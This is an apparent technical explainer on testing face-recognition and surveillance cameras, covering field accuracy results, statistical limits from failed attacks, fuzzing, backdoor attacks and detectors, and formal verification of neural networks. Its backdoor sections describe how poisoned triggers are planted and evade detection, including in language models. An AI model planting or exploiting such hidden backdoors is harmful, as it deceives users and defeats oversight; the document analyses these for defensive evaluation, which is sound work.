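Essex Police began using Corsight's software before much of the independent evidence was available. An equality assessment by Essex Police (2026) lists as evidence US government results from July 2022, which the supplier provided during procurement. It also lists a review of a false alert in October 2024, so the system was in use more than a year before NPL published its evaluation in March 2026.

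University of Cambridge researchers published results from a field test the same month. They recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during an Essex deployment, and the system correctly identified about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. NPL measured 89% at the threshold of 55.

That gap does not establish that performance fell, because it is unclear whether both tests used the same version of the software. The conditions also differed. NPL replayed video from bright days in other cities, matched volunteers against good photographs taken the same day, and had asked them not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. In real use, a watchlist photograph may be old, and the person in it may walk past looking at a phone. Different cameras and crowds could also explain some of the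 gap. To separate these causes, a tester would have to run the Essex recordings through the version NPL tested, then repeat the run with same-day photographs.

Computer Weekly reported that the Cambridge test also found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, and more likely to identify men than women. This finding concerns people who were on the watchlist, so it is separate from the false alerts in NPL's table. NPL's test had shown differences in the same direction, with 94% of Black men and 86% of White men recognised at the threshold of 55, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A buyer who took this to mean that the groups did not differ would not have expected the Cambridge result.

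Essex paused its deployments over the findings. It later said it believed an updated algorithm had corrected the problem and was confident operations could resume. Because of the update, both sets of figures are a less useful guide to how the cameras perform now. The most plausible explanation for the original result is that Essex had not tested its own cameras and watchlists in the street before it began using them, though the supplier's full evidence could change that view.

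### A result the regulator had not seen

The closest thing to a known result that nobody acted on comes from a different use, police searches of stored photographs after an event. NPL found bias in the Cognitec software that searches the UK's Police National Database. According to DIGIT, the data-protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

That doesn't prove that the police ignored the test. According to the government's summary of the *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, police chiefs updated their equality assessments, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to investigate. To establish that somebody ignored the result, an investigator would need to know more than the error rates, including who received the result, when, and what they changed.

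### Brisbane's passengers

BixeLab tested another Cognitec algorithm, FaceVACS B16, with data from Brisbane International Airport in late 2025 and early 2026. Biometric Update reports that the evaluation covered two tasks. In the first, the software compared a passenger's kiosk picture with their passport photograph. In the second, it searched for a face captured at the bag drop among 7,712 stored pictures from the same stage of travel.

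This test is more realistic than a benchmark of posed photographs because it involves real passengers, luggage and airport lighting. The bag-drop search is the harder task, as it was for the turnstile without badges. By the same formula, at a false match rate of 0.002%, a person who wasn't among the 7,712 would have about a 14% chance of at least one false match.

As with TrueID, BixeLab's published conclusion gives no error rates for either task, so there is no prediction to compare with later performance. An airport considering the software would need both error rates at the threshold it plans to use, and then the same rates measured on its own passengers some months after installation.

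## What can be concluded when no attack succeeds?

A laboratory that attacks a turnstile 900 times without success has evidence that similar attacks succeed less than about once in 300 attempts, but the next attack could still succeed. If the laboratory divided those attacks equally among ten types of fake, its evidence about any single type is ten times weaker.

### An upper limit from zero successes

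Suppose every attack has the same probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all n attacks fail is then (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run of failures becomes, so the tester looks for the value of p at which its chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
        p ≈ 3/n
```

The last line works when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3.

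| Attacks, all failed | 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |

The first two rows apply to BixeLab's test of Idemia's software if it used 900 attacks, divided evenly among ten types. It seems more likely that the test used 600, in which case the limits are 0.50% overall and 4.9% for each type. The third row shows what a laboratory could claim for one type of fake after 100 failed attacks with four types.

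The limits in the first two rows are consistent with each other. If nine types of fake never worked and the tenth worked 3.3% of the time, the average over all ten would be 0.33%. A buyer needs the limit for each type, as with measured success rates.

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that p is below the limit. If the true success rate were 11.3%, all 25 attacks would still fail in one test in 20. This matters when vendors choose which results to announce. If 20 vendors submitted products with that success rate, on average one would get a perfect result by luck, and that vendor would have the most reason to publicise it.

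Confidence falls further when the laboratory makes ten claims at once. If the true success rate for every attack type were exactly at its 95% limit, the chance that at least one type would show no successes in testing would be about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). To be 95% confident in all ten limits together, the laboratory could replace 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula, which raises the limit for 90 attacks from 3.3% to 5.7%.

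### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes independent trials, but laboratories often present the same fake several times. In a FIDO test, 150 attempts with one type of mask come from 15 masks, each presented ten times. If all 150 attempts were independent and failed, the upper limit would be 2.0%. If each mask either always works or never does, the other nine presentations add no information, and the limit for 15 failures is 18.1%. The right limit is somewhere in between, but a tester can't work out where from the results, because they are all failures whether or not the attempts are linked. Making more masks is therefore better than presenting the same ones more often.

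The system also has to stay the same. A limit measured on one firmware version, at one match threshold and under one lighting setup, does not automatically apply after any of them changes. The 900 old trials do not support a vendor's argument that an update left the liveness check unchanged, because that is an argument about the software.

Finally, the attacks in the test have to be a fair sample of the attacks that the system will face. Fair sampling is a reasonable aim for accidental failures. For example, a tester can film on randomly chosen evenings to measure how often dusk or rain makes the fence camera miss people. But nobody can draw a random sample of the ideas that future attackers will have.

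### Attackers who choose their method

Suppose there are 1,000 possible recipes for a fake face, and two of them defeat the turnstile every time. A laboratory picks 300 recipes at random and tries each one once. It has about a 49% chance of missing both working recipes. If it does, it can correctly report that at most about 1% of recipes work, since the real share is 0.2%. But an attacker who finds one of the two gets in on every attempt and can sell the recipe to others.

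The limit applies to the share of recipes that work. It would also limit the attacker's chance of success on each attempt only if he picked recipes at random. An adaptive attacker drops recipes that fail, improves those that nearly work, and has no reason to switch once one succeeds. If the system returns a similarity score, he can see which changes bring him closer to the threshold.

A larger test with the same recipes doesn't solve this problem. After 30,000 attempts, the limit for those recipes would be 0.01%, but the attacker could still use one that the laboratory had left out. A red team that could change its methods as it went along would provide better evidence. If that team failed, the owner would learn that people with a certain level of skill and access had worked for a certain number of days without getting in. That result isn't a percentage, and the owner would have to judge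 whether a real attacker would do better.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to address what a tester can conclude when a fuzzer has run for a week without a crash. A biologist who has caught 10,000 insects can use the rare species among them to estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to an unseen species. Similarly, a tester can treat each input as a caught insect and each kind of program behaviour, such as a branch of code that an input reaches, as a species.

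The estimate, named after the statisticians Good and Turing, needs only two counts:

```
chance that the next input shows something new
    ≈ (behaviours seen exactly once) / (inputs so far)
    = 8 / 10,000
    = 0.08%
```

To see why this works, suppose that eight different inputs produced the eight behaviours seen once. If the tester picks one of the 10,000 inputs at random and sets it aside, the chance that it showed a behaviour none of the others did is 8 in 10,000. The next input has nearly the same chance of showing a new behaviour.

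If the fuzzer has found no errors, its first error would be a new behaviour too. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. In this example the bound is 0.08%, which is weaker than the 0.03% that the simpler formula gives for 10,000 independent inputs without a failure. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. At 0.08%, a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second would still find something new almost every second on average, so the tester should leave it running.

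Coverage-guided fuzzers complicate the estimate because they don't sample at random. They keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, which, according to *STADS*, can cause sudden surges in discoveries. Suppose an image decoder rejects every input at the same first check for an hour, so the estimate falls almost to zero. Then one input passes, and the fuzzer finds hundreds of new behaviours within minutes.

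Even a perfect estimate would describe only the inputs that the fuzzer generates. The ZKTeco door terminal accepted a QR code containing a database command. A fuzzer that flipped random squares in QR codes might have had less than one chance in a billion of producing such a code, and could have estimated that chance correctly. But Kaspersky's researchers wrote the code deliberately, so the low probability did not make the flaw any harder for them to exploit.

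### How much reliability can testing show?

The 3/n rule also limits what a tester can establish about ordinary faults, with no attacker involved. Suppose a system must fail no more than once in a billion hours, a level engineers associate with an aircraft's most critical functions. A tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce this to 340 years.

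Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical testing of life-critical software takes an impractical amount of time. They find that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from faults already found and fixed, do not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is dependable enough.

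Multiplying the miss rates of two detectors can replace testing them as a pair only if their errors are independent. If each misses one intruder in 1,000, the pair would miss one in a million under that assumption. Software engineers make the same assumption when they run separately written versions of a program side by side, and Butler and Finelli identify it as the key assumption of that approach. It is doubtful for cameras, because detectors trained on similar footage tend to share mistakes. Showing that their errors are independent could take as much testing as measuring the pair's miss rate directly.

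Most turnstile buyers need a much weaker guarantee than one failure in a billion hours. To show that a turnstile wrongly opens on fewer than one in 1,000 passes, an owner needs about 3,000 passes without an error, which the office site, at 2,000 passes a day, would record in a day and a half. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million passes, or about four years at the same site, and a software update during that time would restart the count.

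This fits Littlewood's view, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that testers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. The two positions are compatible, because a measured limit of one in 1,000 is useful as long as nobody presents it as one in a million or as evidence about attackers.

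### Backdoors

Backdoors are the extreme case of a failure that random testing will not find. The model behaves normally until it receives an input with a trigger that only the attacker knows. Suppose the trigger is a particular pattern of light and dark in 30 pixels. There are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, such patterns, so a tester who tries a million random images has about a 0.1% chance of hitting the right one. If none of the images causes an error, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than three random images in a million would do so. This bound is correct for random images but gives no assurance against an attacker who can produce the trigger at will.

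An attacker at the turnstile would more likely need a physical trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers, including sunglasses and a bandana. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without the objects, then trained three kinds of face-recognition network on data in which a quarter of the images were poisoned. Each poisoned image showed someone wearing the trigger but was labelled as a person the attacker had chosen.

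For six of the seven objects, the networks then identified the wearer as the chosen person in 81% to 100% of test images. For earrings, the rate was 58% to 85%. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test images did not reliably stop the attack. In another experiment, the attacker could poison images of only ten of the 75 people in the training data, and the other six objects still worked 68% to 100% of the time.

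Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary accuracy as negligible, but one network recognised every clean test image without a backdoor and between 90% and 99% of them with different backdoors, excluding the earring backdoor. A ten-point drop might alert a careful buyer who had a clean version for comparison, but a buyer with only the finished product would probably assume the network was mediocre.

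The team also tried four defences on the six more effective triggers:

| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small change that turns any input into one person | Found 0% to 60% of backdoored models, depending on the object |
| Spectral Signatures | Unusual training images | Found 41% to 45% of poisoned images |
| Activation Clustering | Training images that activate different neurons | Found 41% to 54%, but also flagged 58% to 74% of clean images |
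| STRIP | Triggers in images during use | Found 11% to 41% |

Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors for three of the six objects. Removing the images that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network cut the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the defenses' assumption that poisoned and clean images produce different activity inside a network. That assumption may fail if real objects resemble things the network has already learned from ordinary photographs.

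These were small networks that identified each face as one of 10 or 75 known people. The turnstile's matcher compares two templates and can handle people who were never in its training data, so the success rates may not carry over. A vendor's training set is also far larger, and an attacker would struggle to poison a quarter of it, but other attacks have needed a much smaller share, as low as 0.005% in one case cited in the final report on the TrojAI programme.

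### What did TrojAI find?

TrojAI was a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 with the same problem a buyer of the turnstile faces: how to check someone else's finished model for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme built 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

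Two kinds of detector emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is quick but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to search for an input change that sets off the backdoor. It takes more computing time but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

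The table gives the best trigger-inversion AUC listed for several rounds. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Round | Type of model | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Image classifier | 288 | 0.93 |
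| August 2022 | Object detector | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 185 | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifier | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language model | 12 | 1.00 |

These are good results, and the two object-detection rounds are fairly close to the fence camera's task. But the choice of detector mattered a lot. In February 2021, the other two teams in the comparison scored 0.90 and 0.61 on the same models. The perfect score in the last row comes from only 12 models, and none of the rounds used a face matcher.

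As with the weapons scanners, most alarms would probably be false outside a competition in which half the models have backdoors. If one commercial model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, only about one in 112 flagged models will have a backdoor. The false alarms may still reveal weaknesses, because Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn accidental shortcuts that behave much like backdoors and that an attacker could exploit.

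Detectors had mixed results on less reliable backdoors. The language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, some scores fell sharply, in the worst case to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, similar changes lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try a turnstile several times doesn't need a trigger that works every time, so a buyer should ask how a detector performs on unreliable backdoors.

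Reese and colleagues say the programme explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent, and they list defences against adaptive triggers as future work. The TrojAI scores are therefore better evidence about known kinds of backdoor than about backdoors designed to evade these detectors.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in a model that no practical detector can find, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The trainer keeps a secret key, which lets them change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. Nobody without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one using a realistic amount of computing power.

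Their black-box result applies to any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that proves a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester can query both models any number of times and not find an input on which they differ, because that would mean forging a signature. Differential fuzzing of the two versions would therefore find nothing. Seeing examples of the attack doesn't help a tester produce new ones either.

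The black-box guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the model's parameters. The white-box result does, but only for two training methods. The first, Random Fourier Features, passes the data through randomly chosen functions and learns from the outputs. The second trains a simple network with one hidden layer of random neurons. In both, the trainer uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has the finished model, the training data and those random numbers cannot efficiently detect the backdoor.

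Both results depend on mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm:

| Result | Applies to | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the digital signatures |
| White-box | Random Fourier Features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| White-box | One-hidden-layer network of random neurons | Finding a dense cluster hidden in a random network of links (the planted clique problem) is hard |

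Mathematicians have not proved any of these assumptions, but cryptographers have relied on digital signatures for decades, so it would be unwise to count on the first one failing. A more practical limitation is that the white-box proofs don't cover the deep networks in commercial cameras and face matchers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave other popular training methods as an open question.

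A signature hidden in tiny changes to an image would probably not survive being printed, worn and photographed. The black-box backdoor is therefore a greater concern where an attacker can supply image data directly, for example through an injected camera feed or a photograph uploaded during enrolment. It is much less obvious how a person walking past the fence could use it.

### Searching for the trigger

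Trigger searches are still useful despite the theorem, because most attackers may use simpler backdoors. For face recognition, *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) proposes searching a collection of common accessories, such as hats, wigs and sunglasses, for one that sets off a backdoor. This addresses a weakness of earlier methods, which looked for small, localised triggers. However, a clean result covers only the accessories in the collection, and an attacker who knows what they are can choose something else.

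*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a newer theoretical result that favours the defender when attackers can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If training on those examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way.

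This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose white-box attacker tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. It is also of limited help to a buyer, because the defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which the owner of a new turnstile does not have. Kaneko's proof concerns working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It would be most useful after an incident, when investigators had recordings of several successful attacks. Kaneko's experiments used language models rather than cameras or face matchers.

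### Controlling the training

A buyer can instead try to stop anyone from planting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. But their white-box attack requires control of only the random numbers used in training, so the buyer would also have to supply those numbers, get proof that the trainer chose them fairly, or get them from a group of servers of which at least one is honest.

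This method requires considerably more computing than ordinary training. It also works only when the buyer already knows which data and algorithm to use and only needs to rent computers. The vendor of the office's turnstile chose both, and a proof that it trained the model with them wouldn't show that it chose them honestly. A vendor that outsources its own training could make better use of the method. It could also record who supplied each batch of training images, which would make the kind of poisoning that Wenger and colleagues tested harder to carry out and easier to trace.

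### Removal without detection

The remaining option is to treat every model as if it had a backdoor and try to disable that backdoor, for example by training the delivered model a little further on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive this extra training.

They also analyse adding random noise to each input before the model sees it. This can neutralise a backdoor that relies on small changes if the defender knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it, and enough noise to stop a larger trigger may make the model useless on ordinary images. A pair of sunglasses is a very large change compared with a few altered pixels, so noise is unlikely to help much against a trigger that a person wears.

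TrojAI measured removal with a score called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack's success that a method eliminates by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that it keeps. A method that eliminated 96% of the attack's success and kept 98% of the accuracy would score about 0.94. One team reached 0.94 on image classifiers by correcting the network's internal activity as it processed each image. The best entry on a leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can guarantee complete removal.

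A simpler remedy for some triggers that people wear is for a guard at the turnstile to ask them to take off glasses and scarves, as Cohen and Sharif suggested for facial accessories. This removes those triggers even if the guard doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. It would not stop a tattoo or an injected video, and it would not work on an intruder at the fence.

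## What can formal verification prove about these systems?

A colour image of a face measuring 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If each value can move up one brightness step, move down one step or stay the same, there are 3^37,632 possible images, or about 10^17,955, and hardly anybody could tell them from the original. A fuzzer that had tested a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^27 of them. Formal verification can cover the whole set because it works with ranges of values instead of individual images.

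### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that no change within a set limit alters the network's answer for one particular image. In the early framework of *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the user specifies a region around the image in which every picture must have the same label. The region usually has a simple shape. For example, it may contain every image x' in which no pixel value differs from the original x by more than ε:

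```
for every x' within ε of x:  label(x') = label(x)
```

A face matcher has no labels, so the claim has to be about the score. In the usual design, which *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification* (2022) sets out, the software calculates the cosine of the angle between two templates and compares it with a threshold. Local robustness then means that no change within the limit moves this pair of images across the threshold. With the turnstile's threshold at 0.60, there are two kinds of claim:

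```
Ana stays admitted:      score(x', Ana's photograph) ≥ 0.60  for every x' within ε of her live image
stranger stays refused:  score(x', Ana's photograph) < 0.60  for every x' within ε of his live image
```

Ana's stored photograph stays fixed and only the live image varies. The claim about the stranger matters more for keeping intruders out. For the fence camera, the claim might be that the detector still reports the man with confidence above its threshold for every image within the limit.

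A verifier can return a proof, return a counterexample (an image within the limit that breaks the claim), or run out of time without an answer. A sound verifier never returns a proof of a false claim. A complete verifier can settle every claim given enough time, but the time needed may be far longer than is practical.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

In many networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In bound propagation, the verifier starts with the allowed range of each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the whole range for the final score is on the right side of the threshold, the claim holds for every image in the set.

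The difficulty is that these ranges can be much too wide. Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

```
f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)
```

Suppose we want to prove that f = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) is always below 1.5. This is true because f equals the distance between x and y, which is at most 1. But x − y and y − x can each be anywhere from −1 to 1, so each ReLU can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and simple interval bounds only show that f is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both greater and less than y.

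Branch-and-bound solves the problem by splitting it into cases and calculating new bounds for each:

| Case | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x < y | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The two cases cover every input, and both bounds are below 1.5, so the proof is complete. If the verifier had not been able to prove one case, it would have split that case again or searched it for a counterexample.

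Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before they split anything. One way is to put a straight line above each ReLU. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

```
f(x, y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1
```

Here x and y cancel out, so the verifier can prove the claim without splitting into cases. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the verifier usually still has to split.

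Results from the latest verification competition suggest how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that calculates linear bounds but never splits cases, proved eight of 72 claims about a small object detector. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and proved 66. Better hardware may explain some of the gap, since α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

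### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's parameters. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If a large enough majority agree, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the original image can alter the majority's answer. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) gives the radius within which this holds:

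```
R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))
```

Here pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the turnstile's matcher accepts Ana in 90% of noisy copies and refuses her in 10%:

```
R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64
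```

R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a 112 by 112 colour image, a radius of 0.64 covers one-step changes to any set of up to about 26,700 of the 37,632 values. It doesn't cover changing all the values by one step, a distance of 0.76, or changing a single value from black to white, a distance of 1.

The theorem is exact, but the tester has to estimate pA and pB from a random sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this a statistical guarantee. With a Boolean guarantee, the verifier either confirms the property or produces a counterexample. Using more copies helps only up to a point. Even if all 1,000 copies gave the same answer, the tester could be 95% confident only that pA was at least 0.997, and the radius would be only about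 1.4.

The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote. A turnstile that ran the network once on each face would have no certificate. The vendor would therefore have to build the noise and the voting into the product, and every employee would have to wait while the turnstile processed all the noisy copies.

*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* used this method on three face-recognition models, with changes that should leave a person's identity intact. The models had resisted the researchers' attacks well, but their certified accuracy was "remarkably low". The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool the models. That may be true, but low certified accuracy doesn't prove it, because the method can fail to certify an image that no attack would break. The result does show that a model can resist known attacks well and still be far from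 guaranteed robust.

### Patches, rotation and lighting

An adversarial pattern on a badge or a pair of glasses changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside a small radius, which allows only small changes to each pixel. To certify a network against patches, a verifier has to account for any content at any position. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels can take 8,649 positions in a 112 by 112 image. For each position, the verifier could let all 1,200 colour values in the patch take their full range, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything.

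Voting can provide a proof with much less computation. Suppose a network separately classifies 112 overlapping vertical strips of an image, each four pixels wide, and the majority decides whether there is a person. The strips wrap around at the edge. A patch 20 pixels wide touches at most 23 of them. If the vote is 80 to 32 for "person", the worst possible patch changes it to 57 to 55, and the majority is still "person". At 79 to 33, a patch could produce a tie, so the result can't be certified. The guarantee is certain rather than statistical, and it covers every pattern an attacker could print on a patch of that width.

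It still depends on the size of the patch. Patterned glasses span most of a face, so they would touch nearly every vertical strip. A patterned jacket can cover most of what the fence camera sees of a person, leaving few clean strips to vote. Such narrow strips also show very little of a face, so the network will probably be less accurate on ordinary images.

Changes in lighting or rotation affect every pixel in a coordinated way. Brightening an image adds the same number to every pixel value, so a verifier can describe all the brightened versions exactly with one variable. Rotation is harder because each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) reports that earlier methods enclosed these curves in ranges that also contained images no rotation could produce, so a verifier could fail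 to prove that a network was robust even when it was.

Their framework, GCert, instead uses a generative model that represents a change such as heavier rain or closing eyes as movement along a line in the model's internal space. A verifier can then check every point on a section of that line. They report that GCert describes geometric changes about 60% more tightly than the best earlier method, and they apply it to face recognition as well as driving. However, the proof covers only pictures the model generates. If the generated rain or closed eyes look different from what the turnstile's camera records, the proof may not apply on site. Somebody also has to check that Ana still looks like Ana at the end of the line, as with a fuzzer's mutants.

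*veriFIRE* (2026) is closer to a working surveillance product. The researchers encoded properties of an industrial wildfire detector in a form that existing verifiers accept. One was that a stronger signal from the target must not lower the detector's output. Another was that the output stays above the detection threshold for every combination of blur width and strength in a specified range. Both would suit the fence camera, whose output should not fall when a man becomes easier to see.

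### What did the 2026 competition prove?

VNN-COMP gives every verifier the same networks and claims, with a time limit for each claim. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had eleven teams and 24 benchmarks. The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on the benchmarks most relevant to cameras. Some of the time limits are averages.

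| Benchmark | Size | Time limit per claim | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 pixel images | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16, everyday photographs | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
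| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Across the whole main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%. That figure is of little use to a camera buyer because almost a third of the claims concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The shares in the table aren't estimates for typical images either, because α,β-CROWN's developers filtered the test cases. For Tiny ImageNet, they removed claims that a basic method could prove easily. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which they could find counterexamples.

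The YOLO result is the most relevant to the fence camera. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar images, described verifying real-world object detectors as infeasible in most cases. Proving 66 of 72 cases in five minutes each suggests that verification is now practical for a small detector trained to resist attacks. But the benchmark replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and uses images with 8,112 values, while a full high-definition frame has about 6.2 million. The proven claim is also fairly weak, because it requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence, and the published description sets no limit on how far the box may move.

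One benchmark in a secondary track has about 1.2 million input values, which is closer to the size of a real frame. Verifiers had an hour for each of its six claims and found counterexamples to all of them. For a smaller YOLO detector, in which only two inputs varied, verifiers proved 11 of 39 claims and refuted the other 28.

VGG-16 shows that verifying a large network can be possible if the allowed changes are small enough. The claims covered changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, but the pixels were chosen at random, whereas an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

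The moving-camera claims cover much smaller movements than a site needs. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees, but a camera on a pole moves much further than that in a light wind. The benchmark makes the task harder than necessary by giving each pixel its own independent range, which allows images that no camera movement could produce. Any proof is still valid for the real movements it covers.

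Binary networks are an extreme form of quantization, with parameters mostly limited to +1 and −1. No tool proved any of the 45 claims, and α,β-CROWN showed that at least 36 of them were false. The lack of proofs is therefore better evidence that the networks are fragile than that the verifiers are weak.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. In one 2026 benchmark, a network trained for provable robustness to small changes classified 83.5% of small colour photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust. For a network trained for changes four times as large, those figures fell to 57% and 35%. A guard would probably prefer a more accurate detector with no certificate.

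None of the published benchmark descriptions involves a face matcher. GCert and the smoothing study both cover face recognition, but neither provides a standard comparison like VNN-COMP's for classifiers.

### What does a proof leave out?

Nobody has a mathematical definition of which images contain a face, a knife or a person, so a verifier can't prove that a camera will detect every person. *veriFIRE* calls defining the properties to verify a central challenge. The limit ε is a poor substitute for a definition, because a small ε leaves out rain, a turned head and a new haircut, while a large one includes images that people would label differently. If ε allowed enough change to turn the stranger's face into Ana's, the matcher would be right to accept the result, and the claim would be false even though the matcher had made no mistake.

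Each proof covers only images very close to one chosen image, which the network must already get right, as in fuzzing. Two photographs of Ana taken a second apart will differ by more than one brightness step in many pixels because of sensor noise and small movements, so a proof around yesterday's picture guarantees almost nothing about today's. The time needed to prove more pairs in advance grows quickly. Checking 100 strangers against each of 1,000 employees at five minutes a pair would take one machine about 347 days, and would still cover only those 100 strangers in those exact poses.

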